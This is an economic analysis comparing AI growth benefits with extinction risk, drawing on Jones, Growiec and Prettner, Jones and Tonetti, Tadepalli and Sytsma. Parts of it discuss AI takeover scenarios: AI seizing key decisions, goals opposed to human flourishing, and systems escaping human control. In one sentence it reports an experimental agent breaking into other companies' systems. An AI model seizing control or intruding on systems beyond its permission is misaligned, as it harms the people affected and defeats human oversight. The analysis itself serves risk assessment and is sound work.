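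If full automation brings 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, the cutoff also depends on the consumption level from which that growth starts. An economy that passes through partial automation first would start from the higher level. With x = 3.6 and γ = 2, the cutoff for 10% growth then falls from 4.9% to 1.3%. If the growth instead started from today's consumption, the planner would prefer partial automation even with no extinction risk, because matching the 3.6-fold gain would take almost 13 years, and at γ = 2 those early years contain much of the benefit.

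Logarithmic utility gives a very different result. Starting from today, the cutoff for 10% growth is 36%. A one-time 3.6-fold increase in consumption lowers it to 25% if the faster growth would start from today's level, but only to 33% if it would start from the higher level. In the second case, faster growth adds as much welfare as before, and the cutoff falls only because richer people lose slightly more if they die. The cutoff for a singularity remains 100% however rich people already are.

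### Taking the gamble in steps

AI may present society with several risky choices instead of one. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) asks what would happen if a society applied Jones's cutoffs at each one. The concern is that a series of individually acceptable risks could add up to near-certain extinction.

Jones's consumption-only model implies a limit on the total risk a planner would accept over a series of gambles, although neither he nor harsimony works it out. If each gamble doubles consumption, growth afterwards remains 2%, and the gambles follow one another quickly, then at γ = 2 the planner accepts a risk of up to 3.7% for the first doubling, 1.8% for the second and 0.9% for the third. The chance of surviving each step at its cutoff equals welfare before the step divided by welfare after it. Multiplying these ratios cancels the intermediate terms,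 so the combined risk after any number of doublings stays below 7.1%, the cutoff for going straight to the singularity.

Under logarithmic utility, a society would accept a 9.0% risk of extinction to double its consumption and a further 8.3% risk to double it again. After ten doublings, the cumulative risk is about one half, and it approaches certainty as the doublings continue. A ceiling on utility prevents this by limiting the total risk a society would accept for more consumption.

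By the same calculation, most of the extinction risk worth taking for higher consumption is worth taking for partial automation alone. At γ = 2, a planner would accept a risk of up to 5.3% to multiply consumption by 3.6 through partial automation, and then up to 2.0% more to go on to the singularity.

### The risk that partial automation already carries

The cutoffs measured from partial automation assume that stopping there is safe. If it isn't, they apply only to the additional risk of going further. Suppose that partial automation carries an extinction risk of p, and that the whole path to full automation carries a risk of f. The planner continues if

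(f − p)/(1 − p) < δ*

The left side is the chance that going further causes extinction, given that humanity would have survived partial automation. If p is 2% and δ* is also 2%, the planner accepts a total extinction risk of almost 4%. If both paths are equally dangerous, f equals p and stopping doesn't reduce the risk, so the planner should continue however high the risk is.

In slides from February 2026, Jones distinguishes two sources of existential risk that affect p. In one, bad actors use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and takes three months to produce symptoms. In the other, AI itself is like an alien intelligence more powerful than people, who must find a way to keep power over it forever. Partial automation could be enough for an engineered virus, since designing one requires expertise in one field but no ability to run the economy.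 Losing power to AI seems more likely with very general systems, although an AI that is better than people at most tasks might be dangerous before it can do all of them.

Weak links make this timing worse because, in Jones's view, they slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. His examples include hacking of the financial system and an attack on a virology laboratory. In a podcast interview published by McDowell (2026), he recalls that the failure of one $25 rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

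Jones expects AI to match the best software engineers within five years, if it does not already, and worries that attackers could then use it against the electric grid. But at σ = 0.3 and γ = 2, the 1% gain in output from automating all software is worth an extinction risk of less than 0.1%, and the 19% gain from automating all cognitive work is worth only 1.2%. These cutoffs apply to threats such as a virus that could kill everyone, but not directly to failures of the grid or the financial system, which would be disastrous but wouldn't cause extinction.

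A society that stopped at partial automation would therefore still have to deal with misuse. Going further could make misuse more or less dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that very capable AI might design vaccines and enforce nuclear disarmament, but might also design pathogens and make nuclear escalation easier. If the protective effects were large enough, going further could even lower the overall risk of extinction.

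Stopping doesn't have to be permanent either. Jones points out that investment in safety may reduce the risk, and that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk can't be reduced further. His cutoffs apply from that point on. Before then, a society may reasonably turn down a risk below the cutoff, because waiting could bring the same benefits with less danger.

### A model in which the explosion requires an AI takeover

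Growiec and Prettner tie the explosion to the danger more tightly than Jones does. They start from transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and lay out the possible futures as a tree with four branching points:

- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁. If it does not, growth continues much as before.
- It takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂, and people can no longer intervene. If it does not, growth is faster than before but doesn't explode.
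- Its goals conflict with human flourishing, with probability p₃, and people die out at once.
- Its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄, and people die out later.

The probability of catastrophe from AI, often called p(doom), is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄

The only path to what Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", explosive growth without extinction, is for AI to take over, have good goals and keep them.

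Their reason for requiring a takeover is a weak-link argument. Managing companies, governing and commanding armies are tasks the economy needs. If people keep doing them, their slow decisions limit everything else, however good the machines are. Full automation therefore includes automating control. A takeover in this sense can be voluntary and gradual, as companies hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors that have already done so.

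The argument is strongest for decisions that every project has to wait for, and weaker for decisions that people could make rarely and in general terms, such as setting a company's goals or the laws it must obey. If human control of that kind slowed growth only a little, a society could have very fast growth without a takeover, and the choice between growth and safety would be less stark than the tree implies.

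In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, the economy grows at 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and at 5% to 40% with one. Their main case uses 30%, roughly the rate at which computing power has accumulated. Their scenario tree allows for faster growth if transformative AI arrives without taking over, but their calculations leave out that gain. Like Jones, they therefore omit a prosperous middle option, which makes the risky path look better than it should.

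They use the same family of utility functions as Jones, but set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption instead of choosing ū to match how people value their lives. They prefer bounded utility (γ above 1) because most estimates of individual risk aversion support it. They keep the unbounded cases partly because the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks. Jones likewise told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

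The table shows their results for a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. The column on immediate extinction gives the highest probability the planner would accept. The column on later extinction gives the shortest time humanity must survive for the planner to choose AI even though extinction is certain to follow. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the value their cutoffs imply for a year of life, in years of today's consumption.

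| Curvature | Immediate extinction | Certain extinction later | Implied value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | any risk below 100% | 20 years | 3 |
| γ = 1 | 45% | 42 years | 11 |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | about 430 |
| γ = 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | about 47,000 |

With bounded utility, the cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk are tiny more because Growiec and Prettner set zero utility at very low consumption than because utility has a ceiling. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as though someone could live on a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the maximum utility, so even explosive growth can add almost none. A year of life would also be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6.

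Replacing the value of life in Growiec and Prettner's main case with Jones's value of 6 raises the cutoff at γ = 1.5 from 0.28% to about 16%. If partial automation had already made society 3.6 times richer when the explosion began, the cutoff would be about 8%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion a planner should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe, but this conclusion depends on a value of life far above the one people's behavior suggests. Their logarithmic results are much less sensitive to this choice because the implied value of 11 is not far from 6.

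They also model delayed extinction, which Jones's one-time gamble leaves out. An AI that is safe when it takes over may become dangerous later, for example because rapid growth has side effects that it fails to correct. In one version, the yearly chance of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. The planner with γ = 1.5 then never chooses the takeover, because faster growth brings the danger forward while adding less and less to utility. The misplaced zero exaggerates this result too, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

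A planner who tolerates a great deal of extinction risk may still give up a lot of consumption to reduce it. Under logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction rather than forgo the explosion, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction. These choices are consistent because when consumption grows at 30% a year, an 87.5% cut sets people back by only seven years. Spending on safety therefore amounts to a small delay in the explosion, whereas stopping means giving it up.

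Forecasts of the actual risk are in the range where the decision could depend on whether we start from today or from partial automation. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes about 10 points to AI, and the heads of several leading AI companies have given figures of 10% to 25%. The AI estimates are for the total risk from AI, which may be larger than the additional risk of going beyond partial automation.

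A planner with γ = 2 would accept an additional extinction risk of up to 7.1% for an immediate singularity starting from today's economy, but only up to 2.0% in an economy already 3.6 times richer. This planner would therefore accept a 3% risk today but refuse it in the richer economy. The same planner would refuse a 10% risk from either starting point, while a planner with logarithmic utility would accept it from both.

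## When the partial and full paths separate

The risk cutoffs so far assume that a singularity comes as soon as a society chooses it. In Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations, it comes decades later, if it comes at all. For much of that time, an economy on its way to full automation grows just like one that will always need people for a few tasks. Delay shrinks the loss from stopping, because people discount distant gains and will be richer anyway by the time those gains arrive. But other economists expect a singularity only a few years after AI research is automated.

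### How automation feeds on itself

Jones and Tonetti's growth model has a single stock of ideas that makes both machines and people more productive. They first calibrate it to American business as a whole since 1950. In that calibration, a 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 4.1% better at any given task and people 0.5% better. They chose the figure for people by introspection.

Once machines can do a task as cheaply as people, firms automate it. The switch saves nothing at first because the two costs are equal, but from then on productivity at that task grows as fast as the machines improve. Output rises, and a fixed share of it funds research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating the production of goods automates research too. The new ideas then let machines take on more tasks, in a loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

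The flywheel slows for two reasons. Ideas get harder to find, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep the stock growing at the same rate. And because σ is only 0.3, the tasks that people still do limit how much the automated tasks can raise output.

### Three endings at two speeds

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023. Since we can't tell from past data where this trend ends, they simulate three possibilities: machines take over every task, people always do 3% of tasks, or people's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Growth explodes in the first case and eventually sinks to a low rate in the second.

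The outcome of the third case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into further output. In the business calibration, 1% more research spending eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas, and 1% more ideas eventually yields almost 2.9% more output. Multiplying the two gives a Φ of 0.95. Because this is below 1, each round of feedback is slightly smaller than the last, and growth climbs very slowly toward 19% a year instead of exploding. Growth would explode if Φ were above 1.

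A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to rule out explosive growth in the third ending. In the business calibration, machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. With a gap of 3.9 points, Φ would reach 1 by the same formula, and growth in the third ending would be explosive as well.

For roughly the next 75 years, the partial and full paths look the same, so a government that watched only growth statistics could not tell whether it was on the way to a singularity. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth in this calibration rises to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The 2060 gain was 19% in Jones's February slides and 15% in his slides from May.

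The second calibration assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, where their productivity has grown 9.5 points a year faster than people's. This gives a Φ of 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May slides replace this calibration with a faster one, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor describes a version of the paper with the same 13% figure and an even lower σ, 0.2.

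The 2060 date comes from a simulation that begins in 2020 with growth at twice its historical rate, which did not happen. It is better to think of the singularity as coming about 40 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer sector. If that started now, the singularity would come in the mid-2060s.

Forty years is a long time for such strong feedback, since income becomes infinite after 23 years in a simple equation with the same Φ and the same initial growth. Jones and Tonetti attribute their slower explosion to weak links. Jones's example of a slow transition is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

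### What delay does to the loss

Jones's cutoff formula can be extended to a singularity that arrives after T years. He doesn't do this himself. Suppose that consumption grows at 2% until then, with or without the gamble. The welfare gain from the singularity shrinks by the factor

e^(−(R + (γ−1)g₀)T)

where R is the effective discount rate and g₀ is ordinary growth. With both at 2% and γ = 2, the gain halves about every 17 years. Discounting accounts for half of this decline. The other half comes from ordinary growth, which brings people closer to the utility ceiling while they wait.

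The timing of the extinction risk also matters. A society might have to accept the risk today, for instance by building systems that could escape its control long before they make anyone rich. Or the risk might arise only when machines take over the last tasks, and the choice could wait until then. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

| Years until the singularity | γ = 2, risk taken today | γ = 2, risk taken on arrival | γ = 3, risk taken today | γ = 3, risk taken on arrival |
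|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 5.7% | 6.3% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 35 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 75 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

At γ = 2, a planner would accept a 3% risk today for an immediate singularity but not for one 35 years away. If the risk also came 35 years from now, the planner would wait to decide and might accept it then, when consumption would have doubled and the highest acceptable risk would be 3.6%. Waiting would also allow time to reduce the risk, a benefit these figures don't include.

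If the risks come before the benefits, as Jones fears, the columns for a risk taken today are the relevant ones.

A lower discount rate reduces the cutoff for an immediate singularity, but it also makes a distant gain count for more. For a singularity 75 years away, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 0.5% with an effective discount rate of 0.55%, compared with 0.4% at a rate of 2%.

Delay matters much less under logarithmic utility. The planner would still accept any risk below 100% for a singularity, however late, because the welfare gain is infinite. For a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 10%, the planner would accept a risk of up to 36% if the faster growth begins now, 22% if it begins in 35 years and 11% if it begins in 75. Delay reduces the gain only through discounting, because each doubling of consumption adds the same utility however rich people already are.

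### Most of the gain comes before the singularity

In the computer calibration, incomes rise quickly long before they become infinite, rather than growing at 2% for decades until a sudden singularity. In the March simulation, income in 2050 is 7.4 times its trend level, or about 13 times its level in 2020. At γ = 2, people would by then have closed more than 90% of the distance to the ceiling, although they would still be doing some of the work.

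In a rough calculation from the published growth path, again at γ = 2, following the whole path to the singularity instead of growing at 2% forever would justify an extinction risk of about 4% at the start. If a society would otherwise follow the path for 30 years and then return to 2% growth, continuing to the singularity would justify a risk of only about 0.3%, also judged from the start. So if an explosion is gradual, a society that stops late keeps most of the welfare gain it would lose by stopping at the beginning.

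Even a permanent limit on automation could leave people very rich. In the scenario where people keep 3% of tasks, those tasks account for about 9% of today's costs under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions. Making everything else abundant would multiply output by 2.8. In the model, all workers can also move into the remaining tasks, giving each task more than six times as much labor as it has now. Together, these effects make income almost 18 times higher, before counting any improvement in people's own productivity. At γ = 2, that achieves 94% of the welfare gain possible from infinite consumption.

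This figure is on the high side because it is calculated as if every worker were equally good at whatever tasks remain. It also applies only once the limit is reached, which takes well over 75 years in the business calibration. A society that stopped automating before then would not get the eighteenfold gain.

### A singularity from automated AI research

All of this assumes that an economy can stay partially automated. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) give the strongest reason to doubt that. In their model, fully automating software research produces a singularity within six years, even if machines take over only 5% of tasks elsewhere. By most definitions, such an economy is still partially automated, since people still do almost all of the work outside one small industry.

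Their result depends on feedback between sectors. Better software speeds up research on software and can also speed up research on computer chips and other technologies. Better chips then allow more AI systems to run, which speeds up software research again. Higher output adds a second kind of feedback by paying for more research and machines.

An example with invented numbers shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software. Each round is smaller than the last, so an initial 1% grows to a total of 5% and stops. In chips, suppose each 1% leads to a further 0.5%, so an initial 1% stops at 2%. Neither sector explodes alone. Now suppose a 1% improvement in either sector also adds 0.4% to the other. An initial 1% improvement in software grows to 5%, which adds 2% to chips. That 2% grows to 4% within the chip sector,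 which adds 1.6% to software. This is larger than the initial 1%, so the two sectors explode together.

Jones and Tonetti's model cannot produce this pattern because it has only one stock of ideas, as Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey adds that companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever task is holding them back, while in the model new ideas improve all tasks in fixed proportions.

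But feedback between technologies doesn't remove weak links from the production of goods. If σ is 0.3 and machines never do more than 5% of tasks outside software, even unlimited AI labor would raise output there by only about 2%, before workers change jobs. For output to explode, one of these assumptions must be wrong. Tasks might be easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti believe. With σ = 1, a thousandfold improvement in 5% of tasks raises output by 41%, and further improvements keep adding to it.

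New ideas might also make people far more productive at the tasks they keep. A nurse with better drugs and a builder with better materials get more done even if no machine replaces them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth could explode even if humans permanently kept a share of tasks, but ideas would have to raise people's productivity six times as strongly as they assume, which is a large difference. The possibility is still hard to dismiss, because nobody has measured this effect well and their figure comes from introspection.

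The remaining possibility is that automation keeps spreading. A task that only people can do is a bottleneck until a machine can do it, so how much bottlenecks slow growth depends on how fast such tasks are automated. Davidson and colleagues approach bottlenecks this way, using a model of task automation to study how much its speed matters (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). On this reading, 5% is how far automation has spread outside software when the explosion begins, and a society that wanted to keep it at that level would have to intervene.

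### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, asks whether AI research could explode even with fixed numbers of researchers and computer chips. In his model, AI progress helps AI research by raising capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Research can explode only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks with no extra AI labor.

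Tadepalli calculates a return for each of the two. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles, where the ceiling is the most research that could be done if AI labor were unlimited. It rises as the share of tasks that need people shrinks. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1:

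efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = k·s·g_h / ((1−σ)·g_R)

Here g_R is the annual logarithmic growth rate of research staff at the leading laboratories, about 0.86, which means that staff grows about 2.4-fold each year. The corresponding rate for efficiency, g_ν, is about 0.92, so the efficiency return, g_ν/g_R, is 1.07.

The capability return uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so g_h is 1.93 a year. About 46% of that growth (s) comes from better software and the rest from more computing power. The parameter k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work left to people. With σ = 0.61, the capability return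 is 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of draws. He warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published estimates. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten.

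Only the capability condition involves weak links, and it is the easier one to meet. Lowering σ to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 reduces the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.9, which still meets the condition. So low substitutability alone doesn't prevent an explosion in AI research if the human tasks disappear as fast as METR's data suggest. But those data come from 96 software and research tasks with known completion times, and setting a research agenda or managing a laboratory may not follow the same trend.

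In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some research tasks, but research can still explode. The same is true of Jones and Tonetti's third ending with the faster machines. Explosive growth can therefore happen without full automation if the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero fast enough. Growth under partial automation is bounded when that share stays above some minimum, either because some tasks can't be automated or because a society decides not to automate them.

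Tadepalli's calculation leaves out obstacles that could prevent an explosion, especially the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments. It also leaves out the larger feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues study. If better AI led to more and better chips, an explosion would depend less on efficiency gains and could occur even with an efficiency return below 1. An explosion in AI research would not immediately cause an explosion in income, because very capable AI would still have to design robots, build factories and gain permission to use them before it could do much of the economy's physical work.

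### How fast the remaining tasks could go

The disagreement over timing is largely about those physical tasks. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about the end of this decade, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data on automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that learn many tasks at once. Bayesian Investor also thinks the value of σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human. Energy shortages, for example, would then limit growth, but the slow improvement of people would not.

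The blog's forecast assumes that a trend in cognitive work carries over to physical work. Recent research on robot dexterity provides some evidence for this, but a robot that succeeds in a laboratory is a long way from one that can rewire an old house cheaply. A stronger point is that a calibration based on a century of single-purpose machines can't show whether a general-purpose one will follow the same pattern, which is why Jones and Tonetti offer their computer calibration.

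Coey also questions whether the numbers the model holds fixed will stay constant. AI might make it easier for scientists to build on earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of the stock of ideas required research spending to rise 5.7-fold instead of eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. In the business calibration, Φ would then rise from 0.95 to 1.14, and growth in the third ending would become explosive. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

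*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Faster AI progress would therefore not settle the dispute among economists, because two people could expect the same AI systems in 2030 and still disagree about whether weak links would hold growth to 3% or let it reach 30%.

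These models differ on when a society that wants only partial automation would have to stop. If Jones and Tonetti are right, it can automate most tasks, watch what happens for decades and then decide about the last few percent. If Davidson and colleagues are right, the decisive step is automating AI research, which may come while people still do nearly all other work. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. A society that allowed this step and planned to stop afterward might have only a few years to do so, and it would have to keep machines from taking over more tasks while they were improving faster than ever.

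If it could not stop at that point, the extinction risk of the whole path would have to be weighed before AI research was automated. With a singularity six years away and γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk would be 5.7%, three times the cutoff for a singularity 35 years away. An early explosion is worth more risk than a late one, but it leaves less time to find out how large the risk is.

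## RAND's comparison of AI tools with AI agents

A society that kept machines from taking over AI research could still use AI for many other things. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and other advocates of "tool AI" say that controllable systems would deliver most of what people want from AI. The independent writer Gwern Branwen answers that tools can't compete with agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own. Neither side puts a figure on the difference, but the economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) does in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. In his model, built for the research organization RAND, an economy with agents is 3.55 times larger by 2045 than an economy with only tools. The difference in welfare is much smaller than that ratio suggests, and the tools in the model are far weaker than the ones Tegmark has in mind.

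### What each side says about forgone benefits

Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He expects it to provide almost everything people hope for from AI, including new medicines, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and personal tutoring. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would add little to this for now. He would allow AGI once its developers could show quantitatively that it was safe, as makers of jet engines must. The benefits he would forgo are therefore mostly delayed rather than lost, and he thinks it would be worth waiting a couple of decades for them. In a talk quoted in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

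Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, restates the case in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025). He would prohibit systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, but allow those with only one or two of these properties, with stricter rules for those with two. Aguirre writes that a society that stopped there "may lose surprisingly little", because the world already has millions of human experts who could achieve much more with powerful tools. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. He adds that a society can still build AGI after waiting, but may not get a second chance if it rushes and loses control.

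Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2018), gives two reasons to expect a larger loss. The first is that human oversight limits speed. If oversight takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed. This is Amdahl's law, which is the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5. The second is that oversight can make results worse. In chess tournaments that pair people with programs, people's choices once improved play, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

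His other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. On this view, a society that allowed only tools would have slower and less intelligent AI.

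Gwern also argues that an agent must be at least as useful as a tool, because it can always just answer questions instead of acting. This argument doesn't establish how much more useful an agent is, and the essay contains no estimate for a whole economy. Gwern notes a dissenting view from the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a tool. Gwern uses the word for systems that only supply information, such as Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tegmark counts self-driving cars as tools if people can control them. A society that followed Tegmark's rules could therefore get much of the economic value that Gwern attributes to agents.

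How much of the benefit would be available depends on how easily developers can prove that a system is controllable. Aguirre wants every autonomous system to come with a calculated probability of failure and a justification for it. Engineers can calculate this for jet engines, but nobody yet knows how to do so for a general-purpose AI agent. If developers still can't prove controllability, regulators who applied this standard would approve only fairly narrow systems, and the welfare loss would be larger than Aguirre and Tegmark expect.

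Companies have meanwhile kept building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, attributes this to user demand, as Gwern does. In a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark said that passive chatbots were already outdated. An experimental OpenAI agent had just broken into several other companies' systems, but he still expected safety standards to redirect AI companies toward goals such as curing cancer.

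### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma compares two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can do any job at least as well as a person, and it can make copies of itself. The two worlds have different production functions:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A·L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A·(L + ω·N))^0.65

Here Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as people and ω were 1, the effective workforce would double and output would rise by 57%, even with no extra capital. With ten times as many agents as people, output would be almost five times as high.

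The number of agents depends on how much the economy spends on computing hardware. Each year, it invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in hardware, the price of which falls by 15% a year. Each unit of hardware can run a certain number of agents. More agents produce more output, which pays for more hardware to run still more agents. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also begin to replicate themselves, and their number then grows faster than the hardware.

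AI also affects research, which is the only source of better technology in the model. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents become researchers, and each one has as many ideas as 1 to 20 people. In both worlds, ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

In these equations for Agent World, agents substitute perfectly for people, so a shortage of people never holds up production. Sytsma chose this assumption to get a high estimate of what agents could add, and he accepts that growth would be much lower if production needed both people and agents. He also assumes that developers have made agents safe and that adopting them causes no unemployment or political backlash. His figures therefore cover the benefits of agents but not the dangers that might lead a society to stop at partial automation.

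### Results of the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few extreme runs account for much of the gap in 2045 output. Twenty years of growth at 5.8% instead of 2.0% would make an economy 2.1 times larger, and the median rate of 4.6% would make it 1.65 times larger. The average is 3.55 because output in some runs is several orders of magnitude higher with agents, so it is a poor guide to a typical run. A single run with a thousandfold advantage would add 1 to an average over 1,000 runs.

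The size of the gap depends mostly on how many agents a unit of computing hardware can run. Sytsma varies this number a thousandfold because there is no direct evidence about it. The share of output invested in computing and the productivity of agents in research matter next most. The model sets no explicit limit on energy, although agents outnumber people by thousands to one in some runs.

In about 2% of runs, Tool World ends up slightly richer than Agent World. If Gwern is right that an agent can do everything a tool can, this should never happen. It seems to happen because the research equation for Agent World leaves out the AI assistants that help human researchers in Tool World. In the model, a society with only a few weak agents therefore does worse than one with good tools, but a real society could have both.

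Sytsma also finds that agents raise growth dramatically only when they make up at least 90% of researchers. In those runs, growth in 2045 is faster than in Tool World, but he gives the gap as more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points in different passages. The gap is small when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. He concludes that partial use of agents in research may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

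The simulations can't fully support that conclusion, because they don't vary the share of agents in research separately from everything else. In the runs where computing is plentiful and agents need little of it, agents make up 90% of researchers, and vast numbers of them also work in production. A society that used agents in ordinary jobs but kept most research for humans might get much of the extra output, but the model doesn't include that case. A society worried about an explosion in AI research might want that combination.

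### The compensation Tool World would need

Sytsma then asks how much Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. He discounts each run's future output at 8% a year to get a single 2025 value. He applies a utility function with curvature γ to these values and finds the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise for a planner to value the two worlds equally.

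| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required increase in Tool World's output | 23% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| The same in years of 2025 output | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The printed formula for this increase is inverted. It divides the value of Tool World by the value of Agent World, which gives a ratio below 1 and so a negative increase. The text also describes the result as a percentage of Agent World's output. The table's numbers make sense only if the ratio is reversed and the percentage applies to Tool World's output. At every γ, the number of years is about 12 times the percentage, and Tool World's output to 2045, discounted at 8%, is worth roughly 12 years of 2025 output. The mistake therefore appears to be in the printed formula, not the results.

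These amounts are small for a world that ends up 3.55 times richer because Agent World pulls ahead mostly in the second decade, and at a discount rate of 8% a year, a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents today. At Jones's effective rate of 2%, it would count for 67 cents.

In Sytsma's calculation, γ measures how much the planner dislikes uncertainty about how well agents will work. A planner with a higher γ gives more weight to the runs in which agents achieve little, and so asks for less compensation for giving agents up. This effect has little to do with people getting richer over time. If all 1,000 runs gave the same result, γ would cancel out of the formula, and a planner with γ = 0.5 would ask for exactly as much as one with γ = 10.

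Within each run, an extra dollar in 2045 has the same value whether people are by then 50% richer than today or five times richer. The high discount rate may partly account for people being richer in the future, but the same rate applies to both worlds, even though people in Agent World become much richer and would gain less from each extra dollar. The calculation therefore leaves out the main reason to think the loss from stopping might be small.

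Sytsma calls the amounts relatively modest compared with the danger of a catastrophe, and a rough conversion supports this. US output is about $90,000 per person, so compensation of 1.2 to 2.8 years of output is worth about $110,000 to $250,000 per person. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, people would pay that much to avoid a 1% to 2.5% risk of dying. This conversion counts only people alive today.

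If the gap in growth continues after 2045, the required compensation rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 2% to 7%. Sytsma gets this range from a standard formula for the value of output that grows at a constant rate forever. The formula gives a finite answer only if growth stays below the discount rate, so it can't be used to value an economy that keeps growing faster than 8% a year, let alone a singularity.

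Tegmark proposes to delay AGI rather than abandon it, so the cost of delay matters too. Sytsma estimates that starting self-replication one year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's output in the median run, with a range from 20% to 380%. He converts this to 5% of a year's output per month and infers that 24 months of delay would cost as much as the smallest compensation in the table.

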